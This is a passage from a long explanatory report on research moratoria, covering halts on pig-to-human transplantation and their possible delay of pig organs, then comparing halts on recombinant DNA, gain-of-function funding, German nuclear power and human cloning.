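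A year later *Science* published a much larger study, by Khazal Paradis and colleagues, of 160 people from several countries. Some had received pig islet cells, or temporary pig skin for severe burns. Most were Russian patients whose doctors had passed their blood through pig spleens as an experimental immune therapy. Some of the treatments were given 12 years earlier. The team searched the patients' blood cells for PERV DNA, and their serum for viral RNA and antibodies, and found no infections. They did find traces of pig cells in 23 people, in one case eight and a half years after treatment.

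Paradis and colleagues concluded that closely monitored trials should go ahead. Weiss, whose group had shown in 1997 that the virus could infect human cells, wrote in the same issue that "no evidence of risk" is not the same as "evidence of no risk".

He had good reasons for caution. Most of the 160 people had been exposed only briefly, most had normal immune systems, and none was living with a pig organ. Some were exposed for longer because pig cells survived in them, but a few stray cells would probably release much less virus than a whole kidney.

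The study was also too small to rule out a low infection rate. If the true chance of infection were 1.9% per patient, a study of 160 people would still find no cases about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the Swedish islet study, with ten patients, could have missed a rate as high as 26%. Someone dying of organ failure might accept a 1.9% risk. But if surgeons treated 10,000 people a year, that rate would mean 190 infections a year, and any one of them could start an outbreak if the virus spread easily.

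The evidence has improved slowly since then. Denner counts more than 200 people exposed to living pig tissue, with no transmission. *Why was PERV not transmitted during preclinical and clinical xenotransplantation trials* adds 101 apes and monkeys, none infected, but notes that the virus can't use these animals' cells properly. In *Xenotransplantion*, an interview with four transplant surgeons, Jayme Locke cites New Zealand islet patients who were still free of the virus after seven years. Another of the four, Bartley Griffith, still calls PERV an "uncertain but theoretically real risk". His programme let patients' close contacts opt out, and very few did.

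By 1999, researchers had largely ruled out the possibility that patients would routinely catch the virus, but not that infection might occur rarely or only with engineered organs. Governments had to decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept, and Australia imposed its moratorium five years after the *Science* study appeared.

### Australia's dispute over one trial

The Australian halt began with a small study. Bernie Tuch, of the University of New South Wales, wanted to give diabetics islet cells from a screened herd of pigs. A local ethics committee approved the plan after years of deliberation, and the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported it in March 2000. Peter Collignon, an infectious disease specialist who wanted global rules for xenotransplants, called for a halt until Australia had at least national rules.

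By mid-August the study was on hold. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which funds Australian research and issues guidelines to ethics committees, had referred it to an expert panel. The panel advised against the trial, citing a lack of evidence that patients would benefit, a risk to the community that nobody could quantify, and doubts about the safety of the pig cells. The NHMRC also wanted treatment trials in monkeys or apes first.

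Unfortunately for Tuch, researchers at the Scripps Research Institute in California reported that same month that pig islets had spread PERV widely in mice with suppressed immune systems. In his own mouse study, Tuch found that the virus had passed to the animals, though he said it had not infected them. Since mice lack the receptor for PERV, it is hard to know what either result meant for patients.

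The NHMRC then set up a working party to write guidelines and consult the public. It asked people how Australia should proceed with xenotransplantation, but not whether it should. The first round, in 2002, drew 97 written submissions, and most respondents were opposed. For the second round, in 2004, the working party hired a public relations company and received 343 submissions. Its chairman thought SARS and bird flu had made Australians more afraid of animal tissue than they had been 18 months earlier.

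Opinion polls were largely inconclusive. One for the drug company Pfizer and the group Transplant Australia found that 70% of people would accept an animal organ in a life-or-death situation. Another, for a group opposed to animal research, found that only 5% knew what xenotransplantation was and that 31% were against approving trials. Both polls could easily be accurate, because someone can want a treatment in an emergency and still dislike the idea of trials.

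In September 2004 the working party advised against whole-organ trials for at least five years, but recommended an "extremely cautious" go-ahead for trials of animal cells under strict regulation. The NHMRC's council accepted the advice on organs and announced a five-year moratorium. In December it rejected the advice on cells and extended the moratorium to cover them, along with devices that pass a patient's blood over animal tissue. The following March it explained that nobody had adequately resolved the risk of spreading animal viruses, and that trials were unlikely to do participants much good in the foreseeable future.

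No law enforced the moratorium. *NHMRC sets five-year moratorium on organ xenotransplantation* (Krelle, 2004) explained that ethics committees could refuse a trial on the basis of the NHMRC's guidelines alone. This made the moratorium easy to lift, because the council could change its advice without going to parliament. It set a review for December 2009 and asked its expert panel for updates in the meantime, so that it could reconsider earlier if the evidence changed.

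### The 2009 review

The NHMRC kept to its date and brought experts from Australia, New Zealand, Europe and the United States to a workshop in Canberra in August 2008. It published a discussion paper the following year. The paper concluded that the risk from animal viruses was low and that regulators could manage it by selecting and screening herds. It also argued that pig tissue might be safer than human tissue, because breeders can keep pigs in isolation and test them for years, while human donors usually die unexpectedly.

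Recent events gave this argument some force. Three Australians had died of an animal virus after receiving organs from a human donor in late 2006. A few months later, islet transplants between humans stopped around the world when researchers learned that the manufacturer of a standard enzyme had used material from cow brains. Critics replied that nobody can screen a pig for an undiscovered virus, which is also true of human donors.

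On 10 December 2009 the council ended the moratorium, calling the risks "minimal and acceptable given the potential benefits", provided trials were properly regulated (Dean, *Xenotransplantation ban lifted in Australia*, 2009).

Peter Sainsbury, a public health professor who sat on the council in 2004, objected that it should have asked the public first. Like Fritz Bach in 1998, he argued that the community takes most of the risk. In *Dissent over animal to human transplants* he recalls that people at the earlier consultations were unusually upset. The working party's report had recommended that any review include public consultation, but the council never endorsed the report.

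Sainsbury's objection is hard to dismiss, because the council had cited public concern when it announced the moratorium. If that was a good reason to stop trials, the council should have checked whether people were still concerned. It could reply that the few hundred people who write submissions don't represent the public, but then it shouldn't have relied on them in 2004 either.

### When could Australian trials begin?

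Trials could not start immediately after the December 2009 decision. According to the Science Media Centre's *Animal to human transplants get the Aussie go-ahead*, the council's conditions included an oversight system with a patient register, and new guidance for researchers and ethics committees. Dean says Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also had to create a framework for the trials first. He reports that the guidance was already out, but this seems to be a mistake, because in 2015 Cheng could find only archived documents on the NHMRC's web page.

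Anthony d'Apice, a Melbourne immunologist and former president of the International Xenotransplantation Association, warned at the time that the pigs would be the greatest hurdle. Researchers needed expensive breeding and isolation facilities, but they couldn't design them until the TGA had decided what it required, and few people would pay for them while nobody was allowed to use the pigs. The NHMRC admitted in its discussion paper that the moratorium had delayed the rules and the facilities, though the council had never meant to impede laboratory research.

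The sources give no date when all the conditions were in place. Hawthorne and colleagues summarise an international registry of xenotransplant trials between 2010 and 2020, and mention trials in New Zealand, Argentina, China and the United States but none in Australia. In practice, the halt may therefore have lasted at least twice the five years the council announced.

When the council acted, it had addressed only some of its reasons for the moratorium. The best human evidence about PERV was already five years old when the moratorium began, and d'Apice pointed out that the progress since then had been in guidelines and procedures, not in clinical trials. Better rules were a reasonable response to a risk that regulators thought they could manage. But there was still little evidence that the treatment worked, and the council had not consulted the public again. The review date forced the council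 to decide, but it could have reached much the same decision in 2004 by accepting its working party's advice on cells.

### Canada's unanswered question

Canada's consultation also began because a scientist was planning a trial of pig cells. In 2001 an advisory group asked Canadians whether the country should proceed with xenotransplantation and, if so, under what conditions. It surveyed 1,519 people by telephone and invited 107 others, chosen mostly at random, to six regional forums, where they spent two and a half days questioning experts. People became more likely to oppose xenotransplantation after learning about it. At the forums 46% said yes with conditions and 19% said no for now, which leaves about 35% who said no outright. The group reported that most informed Canadians did not support it "at this time", and recommended against trials.

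James Wright, a xenotransplant researcher who had served on the expert group behind Canada's draft safety standard, instead added the 46% to the 19% and concluded that about two-thirds supported xenotransplantation as a possible future treatment. Both sums are correct, but neither does much to show whether Canada should have allowed a trial in 2001. A split of 54% to 46% among 107 people is too close to show what the whole country would have thought, because the margin of error is about nine points either way.

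Wright's criticism of the question itself is stronger. The organisers asked about all xenotransplants together, although a capsule of islet cells and a pig heart carry different risks. They also didn't show participants the draft standard, even though one of their main worries was that Canada lacked proper rules.

The government never adopted an official policy, and Health Canada kept revising its standards. Edna Einsiedel and colleagues, who studied the consultation, suggested that the delay amounted to a de facto moratorium. Cheng found that no trial of this kind had taken place in Canada by 2015. Some of the public's conditions, such as better rules and more animal research, may have been met years earlier, but no official had to check because the government had made no decision.

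### Britain and New Zealand

Britain, which Hawthorne and colleagues list among the countries with a moratorium, had something closer to a licensing scheme. In 1997 the government set up the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority to advise, one proposal at a time, on safety, effectiveness and animal welfare. The authority approved no organ trials before the government disbanded it in 2006 and left the work to the ordinary research regulators.

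It is hard to say how much research the authority held back. Imutran, the British company that had bred the first pigs engineered for transplants, was the most likely applicant, but it closed its British research after an animal rights group published leaked documents about its experiments in 2000. The authority's doubts about safety and effectiveness were still reasonable when the authority closed, because no one had yet shown that a pig organ could keep a person alive for long.

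New Zealand reached a working trial sooner than Australia. Its government decided in 2005 to consider proposals case by case, according to the Science Media Centre, and Cheng dates the end of its moratorium to December 2006. In 2009 Living Cell Technologies won approval to treat eight diabetics there. In 2004, when Australia extended its ban, the company's head had played down the effect, saying the company had never really intended to run trials in Australia or New Zealand.

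The trial eventually treated 14 people. The company sealed the pig islets in capsules, so the patients didn't need immunosuppressive drugs. They had fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, but their average blood sugar did not improve. The company later put pig brain cells into 12 people with Parkinson's disease, and few if any of them showed any change in their condition. New Zealand had reasonably ended its halt before anyone knew whether the treatment worked, since only a trial could have shown that it didn't work very well. The patients also provided some of the best evidence on PERV, at least for encapsulated cells.

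While these countries debated, some trials went ahead elsewhere. In Mexico City, Rafael Valdés González gave pig cells to at least 22 young people with diabetes, two of them Canadian, and worked with researchers in Canada and New Zealand. Specialists abroad protested, and the local authorities eventually shut the programme down. Collignon had warned about this kind of haven. In May 2004 the 192 countries of the World Health Assembly responded to such cases with a resolution urging governments to allow xenotransplantation only under effective national controls. The resolution gave regulators an alternative to a ban, and the NHMRC cited international guidance of this kind when it lifted its ban.

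### Organs from apes and monkeys

The FDA's restriction on primate organs has lasted far longer than its hold on pig tissue. The agency announced the restriction in the notice *Guidance for Industry* (April 1999) and put it into effect immediately, while still inviting comments.

The evidence against primate transplants was in some ways more worrying than the evidence about pigs, because it came from patients. The U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001), which CDC reprinted, notes that researchers had found baboon cells carrying several viruses in people who had received baboon livers. A group of 44 virologists was among those opposed to using primates. The FDA wanted better data on infection, and it wanted a federal advisory committee to consider, with public discussion, whether such transplants would ever be appropriate.

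BioCentury's *Xenotransplant safety* (1999) expected the guidance to have little direct impact on most companies, since they were working with pigs.

The guidance still appears to be in force. The FDA's *Xenotransplantation Action Plan* listed it as late as 2009. In a briefing paper for its advisers, the FDA (2022) wrote that early discussions had "promptly excluded" primates as a source of organs because the monkey virus SIV is so similar to HIV. The agency asked the advisers many questions about pigs but none about lifting the restriction on primates.

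After more than 27 years, the reason for this halt still holds, since nobody has shown that primate organs are safe. But hospitals probably wouldn't be using primate organs even without the guidance. Pigs grow quickly, have large litters and are easier to engineer, and far fewer people object to killing them. Transplanting a baboon heart would first require years of research on baboon viruses, and the companies that could afford that research have invested in pigs.

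## Did the halts or the science delay pig organs until the 2020s?

Pig cells were back in American patients about three months after the FDA's hold of October 1997. But the first modern transplant of a pig organ into a living patient came in January 2022, when surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a dying man a heart from a gene-edited pig. The science was responsible for most of the 24-year gap, because the human body destroys pig organs and nobody knew how to prevent it. There is also some truth to the argument that the halts, and the fear of PERV behind them, drove away companies that might have solved the problem sooner.

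### Hyperacute rejection

An ordinary pig organ connected to a person's blood supply usually dies within minutes or hours. Antibodies already in the blood attach to the lining of the organ's blood vessels and activate complement, a set of blood proteins that destroy cells. The vessels leak and clot, and the organ fails. Doctors call this hyperacute rejection.

The antibodies' main target is a sugar called alpha-gal. Pigs and most other mammals make it with a single enzyme, but humans, apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia have no working version. Ryczek, Hryhorowicz and colleagues (2021) explain in *CRISPR/Cas Technology in Pig-to-Human Xenotransplantation Research* that babies develop antibodies against alpha-gal because some gut bacteria carry it. These antibodies can make up 1% of all the antibodies in a person's blood, so the body is prepared to reject a pig organ even without earlier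 contact with pigs. Pig cells have proteins that restrain complement, but they work poorly against human complement.

Researchers first tried removing the antibodies. In 1989 the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre filtered them from baboons' blood before transplanting pig kidneys, and achieved a record survival of 22 days, according to *Contributions of Europeans to Xenotransplantation Research* (Iwanczyk, Vasudev and colleagues, 2025). Other teams connected one pig organ to absorb the antibodies, then replaced it with a fresh one. Neither method worked for long, because the body makes new antibodies within days.

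Imutran, the British company, instead changed the pig by adding a human gene for one of the proteins that restrain complement. The first litter was born in the last days of 1992. Hearts from these pigs survived for a median of 5.1 days in monkeys and baboons that received no immunosuppressive drugs, and for up to 62 days in animals that did. But the surgeons had attached the pig hearts to blood vessels in the abdomen or neck and left the animals' own hearts to support the circulation.

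A better solution was to breed pigs without alpha-gal. A group in Oklahoma that had identified the sugar as the main target understood this in the early 1990s, but nobody could yet switch off a chosen gene in a pig. The standard method in mice needed embryonic stem cells, which nobody had managed to grow from pigs. Cloning let scientists edit an ordinary pig cell instead and make an embryo from its nucleus. In 2002 and 2003, two groups used cloning to produce pigs without the enzyme that makes alpha-gal, more than a decade after the Oklahoma group had the idea.

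### What happened after alpha-gal

Organs from the new pigs largely avoided hyperacute rejection but still failed after weeks or months. *Progress in Xenotransplantation* (Eisenson, Hisadome and Yamada, 2022) describes how the recipient's immune system develops antibodies against other pig molecules. Many pig proteins differ slightly from their human equivalents, so these antibodies have many possible targets. Pig blood vessels also fail to control primate clotting properly, and small clots block the vessels inside the organ.

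The usual transplant drugs did not stop the new antibodies. In 2000 Leo Bühler, working in Boston, found that baboons did not make them if he blocked CD154, a molecule that immune cells use to activate one another. Iwanczyk and colleagues write that every truly successful drug regimen in monkeys and baboons since then has interfered with the same signal. But the first drugs of this type caused blood clots in people, so companies dropped them and transplant researchers had to wait for safer versions.

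Researchers also wanted to change more of the pig's genes, which was slow work until CRISPR, a much easier method of editing DNA, became available in 2013. The Maryland heart came from a pig with ten genetic changes. The breeders had switched off the genes for alpha-gal and two other sugars that human antibodies attack. They had also switched off a growth gene so that the heart would not become too big for the patient, and added six human genes to restrain complement, clotting and inflammation. Eisenson and colleagues say that the field is still divided over which changes are necessary, partly because it costs so much to make each kind of pig and test its organs in primates.

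### The benchmark of 2000

In 2000 a committee of the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation proposed a standard for when to try pig hearts in people. About 60% of monkeys or baboons should survive for three months with a pig organ keeping them alive, and at least ten animals should have lived that long. At the time, the longest a pig heart had kept a monkey or baboon alive was a little over a month.

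The table gives the longest survivals by period. They flatter the field, because most animals died sooner.

| Period | Pig or treatment | Organ and recipient | Longest survival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Antibodies filtered from the baboon's blood | Kidney, baboon | 22 days | Iwanczyk and colleagues |
| 1990s | Human complement gene added | Heart, not supporting the circulation; monkeys and baboons | 62 days | Iwanczyk and colleagues |
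| Before alpha-gal removal | Human complement gene added | Kidney, baboon | 29 days | Eisenson and colleagues |
| Soon after 2003 | No alpha-gal; pig thymus tissue transplanted too | Kidney, baboon | 83 days | Eisenson and colleagues |
| By 2022 | Several genes changed | Kidney or heart, baboon | Over 6 months | Eisenson and colleagues |
| By 2022 | Several genes changed | Kidney, macaque | Over 1 year | Eisenson and colleagues |

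Even the 83-day kidney, an exceptional result, fell about a week short of three months. A team in Munich came close to the benchmark for hearts in 2018, when four of the last five baboons in its study lived at least 90 days, but four animals were fewer than half the number the committee wanted.

The Munich pigs had only three genetic changes, all made without CRISPR. The team got its better results partly by pumping cold, oxygenated fluid through each heart before the transplant and by using drugs to stop it from outgrowing the baboon's chest. *Revolutionizing medicine* is therefore wrong to suggest that only the lack of modern gene editing held the field back. Some of the missing techniques were surgical, and a well-funded team might have found them earlier.

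The benchmark may also have been a little too strict, because an organ designed for a person may do worse in a monkey than in a patient. Macaques and baboons have one of the three sugars that breeders now remove from pigs, so they have no antibodies against it. Removing it can even make their antibodies bind to pig cells more strongly, perhaps because the removal exposes something else they bind to. But the organs of 2000 failed long before such details mattered.

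### Why Novartis closed Imutran

If the halts delayed pig organs at all, they probably did so by frightening investors. David White, a Cambridge immunologist, founded Imutran with the surgeon John Wallwork and a local businessman. In 1995 the company hoped to put pig hearts into patients the following year, but it never did. Novartis, which owned Imutran by the time of the London experiments on PERV, closed it in 2000 and moved its know-how to Immerge, a new company in Boston.

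Iwanczyk and colleagues attribute the closure to pressure from British animal rights activists and worry about the legal consequences if a patient caught PERV from a transplant. Emanuele Cozzi, a co-author, worked on White's team, so their account is close to first-hand. They do not blame the animal results, which they call encouraging. However, Cozzi helped to produce those results and may be inclined to look elsewhere for the cause, and the review cites no company document for Novartis's reasons.

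The dates fit the PERV explanation only loosely. Novartis kept Imutran open for about three years after the London paper. In that time, Khazal Paradis of Imutran led the study of 160 people exposed to pig tissue, which found no infections. If the risk of infection had been decisive, Novartis would have had more reason to leave in 1997 than in 2000. Its lawyers might have disagreed, since a study of that size could not rule out a rare infection, and the company could have faced enormous claims if one had spread.

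By 2000 Novartis also knew that transplanted pig organs did not last. Drug companies accept legal risks for products that sell, but pig organs were still years from being usable. If pig hearts had been keeping baboons alive for a year, Novartis would have had much more reason to insure itself and continue. PERV probably made it easier to give up on a project that was already disappointing, though it is impossible to say how much without the company's internal papers.

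Some of the funding also continued after Imutran closed. Novartis's new venture, Immerge, produced some of the first pigs without alpha-gal, which were the most important advance of the following decade. The larger loss came later, when Novartis stopped paying and no drug company of similar size replaced it. Revivicor, which grew out of the other group that had made such pigs, struggled for funds until the American company United Therapeutics bought it in 2011.

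### Pigs without working PERV

Clean breeding cannot remove PERV, but CRISPR offered a way to disable it inside the pig's DNA. A short piece of guide RNA leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, usually 20 letters long. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters, which can stop the gene from working. PERV copies are scattered across the pig's chromosomes, but they all carry nearly the same gene for copying viral RNA into DNA, so the same guides can direct the enzyme to every copy.

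In 2015 a Harvard group that included George Church and Luhan Yang disabled all 62 copies of PERV in PK-15, the line of pig kidney cells used in the London experiments. The edited cells passed the virus to human cells up to a thousand times less often. PK-15 cells cannot grow into a pig, so the researchers next disabled all 25 copies in ordinary pig cells and cloned pigs from them. In 2017 they reported 37 piglets with no working PERV.

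Disabling PERV requires cutting a pig's DNA in dozens of places, which carries risks. Ryczek and colleagues warn that cells sometimes repair cuts badly, losing long stretches of DNA or joining pieces of different chromosomes. The pigs also need the other changes that prevent rejection, so disabling PERV adds work for the breeder without making the organ last longer.

The FDA has not required PERV-free pigs. In May 2026 it cleared a trial of pig hearts made by United Therapeutics (2026), whose list of ten gene changes covers compatibility, rejection and growth but not PERV. The company must instead screen recipients for animal infections for the rest of their lives. This is essentially the approach the FDA took in 1998, when it allowed trials to resume with tests and monitoring. eGenesis, which grew out of the Harvard work, markets its PERV-free pigs as safer. They may be, but United Therapeutics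 reached patients first without that feature.

Removing alpha-gal from pigs to prevent rejection gave PERV a slight advantage, because the virus particles these pigs release also lack this sugar, which human antibodies attack. The FDA still let the transplants go ahead.

### The first patients

The Maryland patient, David Bennett, was too ill for a human heart or a mechanical pump, and the FDA allowed the operation on compassionate grounds. He lived for about two months. His doctors then found that the heart had carried porcine cytomegalovirus, a relative of a common human herpesvirus. The breeder had tested the pig with nasal swabs, which missed the dormant infection. The virus may have contributed to the heart's failure, although Bennett was very frail and had received a blood product containing antibodies against pig tissue.

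Researchers already knew that this virus shortened the survival of pig organs in baboons. Breeders can remove it from a herd by separating piglets early and testing them properly. Regulators had worried about PERV for 25 years, but a more ordinary pig virus caused the trouble. This supports the FDA's insistence on good tests, though it doesn't make the worry about PERV foolish.

Maryland surgeons transplanted a second pig heart in 2023, and two patients received pig kidneys in the spring of 2024. AP's *New Hampshire man resumes dialysis after record 271 days* (2025) reports that both hearts and both kidneys were short-lived, and that surgeons then began choosing patients who were less sick. One of the kidney patients, the first living person to receive a gene-edited pig kidney, died after 52 days from heart problems that his doctors considered unrelated to the transplant. In November 2024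 another patient, Towana Looney, received a kidney from a United Therapeutics pig. It worked for 130 days, the record until Tim Andrews passed it in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Andrews received an eGenesis kidney at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2025 and went 271 days without dialysis. According to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*, an early episode of rejection responded to treatment, but after about six months Andrews developed an infection and his doctors reduced his immunosuppressive drugs. The kidney's small blood vessels then became damaged and inflamed, and surgeons removed the kidney in October.

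Andrews got a human kidney in January 2026. The hospital calls the pig kidney a bridge, which is fair, although he spent the 82 days between the two kidneys back on dialysis. It was still valuable to learn that he could accept a human kidney afterwards, because doctors had feared that a pig organ might provoke antibodies that would make a later human transplant harder. They found no sign of this.

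The 271-day record has since been broken. In September 2026 eGenesis announced that one of its five recipients had gone more than nine months without dialysis and still had the pig kidney. Three of the five had gone more than eight months, and two had received human kidneys. These are good results for an experimental organ, but a human donor kidney often works for more than a decade.

No recipient is known to have caught PERV. Andrews's doctors found no transmission of any pig pathogen, but that is weak evidence about PERV because scientists had disabled the virus in the pig that supplied his kidney. Recipients of United Therapeutics organs provide a better test because those pigs had working copies of the virus. But there have been only a handful of these recipients, most had their organs for less than five months, and a retrovirus can stay hidden for years.

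### The trials so far

The FDA has cleared four trials of pig kidneys and hearts, and has also allowed eGenesis to run clinical studies of pig livers. United Therapeutics runs EXPAND, which began with six kidney patients at two centres and may grow to 50, according to NYU Langone Health. The second transplant followed the first after a 12-week wait, and outside experts review the data before the trial expands. The company has also announced the first transplant in EXTEND, its trial of a kidney with pig thymus tissue attached, according to a headline in Morningstar's *United Therapeutics Corp UTHR*. The thymus trains immune cells, so doctors hope the extra tissue will help the patient's body tolerate the kidney.

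| Trial | Organ | PERV disabled? | Planned patients | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPAND | Kidney | No | 6, then up to 50 | Transplants began in 2025 | NYU Langone Health |
| EXTEND | Kidney with thymus tissue | No | – | First transplant in late 2026 | Morningstar |
| EXPRESS | Heart | No | Up to 2, then more | Cleared in May 2026 | United Therapeutics |
| RESTORE | Kidney | Yes | 33 | Due to begin in early 2027 | eGenesis |

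None of these trials has yet reported whether the organs work better than dialysis or other treatment. In its August results, United Therapeutics (2026) listed its organ trials as under way or planned but gave no outcomes for patients. The company is confident enough to build before approval, and in October it opened a site in Houston to produce organs commercially (Adkison, 2026, *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs*).

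Progress is slow even with permission. The FDA had cleared the eGenesis trial by September 2025, but the company does not expect to begin it until the first quarter of 2027, more than 15 months later, even though no halt is in force.

### How much delay did the halts cause?

The American hold itself probably didn't delay organ transplants, because in 1997 nobody had a pig organ that could keep a baboon alive for long. Without any halts, Imutran might have tried its pig hearts in patients in the late 1990s, and doctors would have learned something from the attempts. But the patients would almost certainly have died quickly, and early deaths can stop a field too. After the first human heart transplants in the late 1960s, most recipients died within months and nearly every hospital gave up the operation for about a decade.

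If the halts in rich countries had been holding back a workable organ, somebody would probably have used it in a country with looser rules. Hawthorne and colleagues describe an international registry of 29 xenotransplant protocols in 12 countries between 1995 and 2010. Nine of those countries had no national rules that met international guidelines, yet all 29 protocols used either cells or organs kept outside the body. An Indian surgeon did transplant a pig heart in 1997, but the patient died and police arrested the surgeon. This comparison is only a rough check, because the best engineered pigs belonged to a few Western companies and surgeons in the other countries could not easily get them.

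The remaining possible cause of delay is a lack of money. About 15 years passed between the first pigs without alpha-gal and the Munich results, and much of that time went on expensive work with pigs and baboons. If the field had kept a backer as rich as Novartis throughout, and this had shortened the work by a third, pig organs would have arrived about five years earlier. But the halts were only one reason for the lack of money. The London experiments would have worried a company's lawyers even if no government had reacted, and the activists and the failing organs would also have put off backers. It is therefore hard to blame the halts for more than about half of those five years.

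A reasonable estimate is therefore that the halts delayed pig organs by zero to three of the 24 years between the FDA's hold and the Maryland transplant. The figure of a third is a guess, and if money could have halved the 15 years, the upper limit would be nearer four. A ten-year delay would require both that Novartis left almost entirely because of the halts and that its money could have solved most of the remaining problems.

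## Why do some halts persist while others end?

Psychedelics and pig organs are a biased sample of research halts. People study them because the treatments arrived late, so the two cases can show how a long delay happens but not how often a halt leads to one.

Looking only at the halts in force today would also overstate how often halts persist. Suppose governments start ten halts a year, nine that last one year and one that lasts thirty. After thirty years, 39 halts are in force at any time, and 30 of them (77%) are long ones, though only 10% of all halts started are long.

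Finding out how long halts usually last would require a list that included the short and forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have made one. The closest attempt is *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016), in which Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria in diplomacy and science. They call the existing literature "strikingly thin" and found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. But they chose moratoria that had caused major debate and that other scholars had already written about, so little-known ones are missing. RAND Europe compared the oversight of science and technology in ten cases, but did not set out to measure how long halts last.

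An essay on Verfassungsblog, a German law blog, points to a long list of technologies that people delayed or gave up, but some of the delays involved no halt. In England, for example, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Five of Herzog and Parson's cases concern science. Three of those halts have ended at least once: the one on recombinant DNA within a year, the US pause on gain-of-function funding after three years, and the European Union's unofficial stop on approving new genetically modified crops after about six. The other two, on human cloning and on federal money for embryo research, became bans. Five famous cases can't reliably show how often halts end, but they show that a halt on research need not become permanent.

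### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 biologists published the first experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Some colleagues feared an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to put off the two riskiest types of experiment until they understood the hazards or could contain them. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but they all complied, according to Herzog and Parson.

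The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and set safety measures for each level. They agreed to resume most of the work, despite strong objections from a minority, and held back only experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms or more than ten litres of culture. For most researchers the halt had lasted seven months.

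The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks. Laboratories have since run millions of these experiments without a hazardous incident. The guidelines far outlasted the halt, and NIH proposed replacing them only in August 2026, nearly 50 years after introducing them (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

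The scientists who called this halt worked in the field. They had good reason to choose conditions they could meet, and they wanted to act before Congress imposed something worse. An agency that halts other people's work doesn't have the same incentive to end the halt quickly.

### Gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn what might evolve in nature. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

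In October 2014 the government imposed its own halt, stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the halt to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. When the government announced the halt, it also explained how it would end (U.S. Government, 2014). An advisory board would make recommendations, a scientific conference would discuss them, and the government would adopt a new policy, all in less than a year. Agency heads could exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

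The gain-of-function funding halt lasted 38 months. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished in June 2016, after 20 months. The White House took another seven months to issue guidance, and the health department took eleven more to turn it into a review framework. Nearly half of the halt came after the advisers had finished. NIH lifted the halt on the day the framework appeared, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

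Even then, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the halt ended. That was sensible, but a cautious person could say the same of almost any new safeguard.

### The new suspension

The halt returned in a broader form eight years later. In May 2025 the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the government had written a new policy, due in 120 days. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

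The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took 441 days to arrive and replaced part of the suspension with a ban. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas the 2014 halt covered three kinds of virus. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work.

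Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban, but the suspension continues until the panel exists and agencies have issued guidance. The policy gives 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Even on the earlier date, the suspension would have lasted more than 18 months, though it could have ended after four.

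The 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Some critics consider tuberculosis an odd target because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says the new US policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

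The government must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban stays in force if the reviewers change nothing.

### Halts that hardened

Some critics of an AI pause cite Germany's nuclear moratorium as a warning. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. The reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed in June. The oldest reactors never restarted, and the country's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

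However, Germany had decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium suspended that unpopular extension, and Germany mostly returned to its earlier plan. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a temporary halt can become permanent on its own.

After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, California banned human reproductive cloning for five years. In 2002, before the ban expired, legislators made it permanent. Dozens of countries have also banned the practice, most without a review date.

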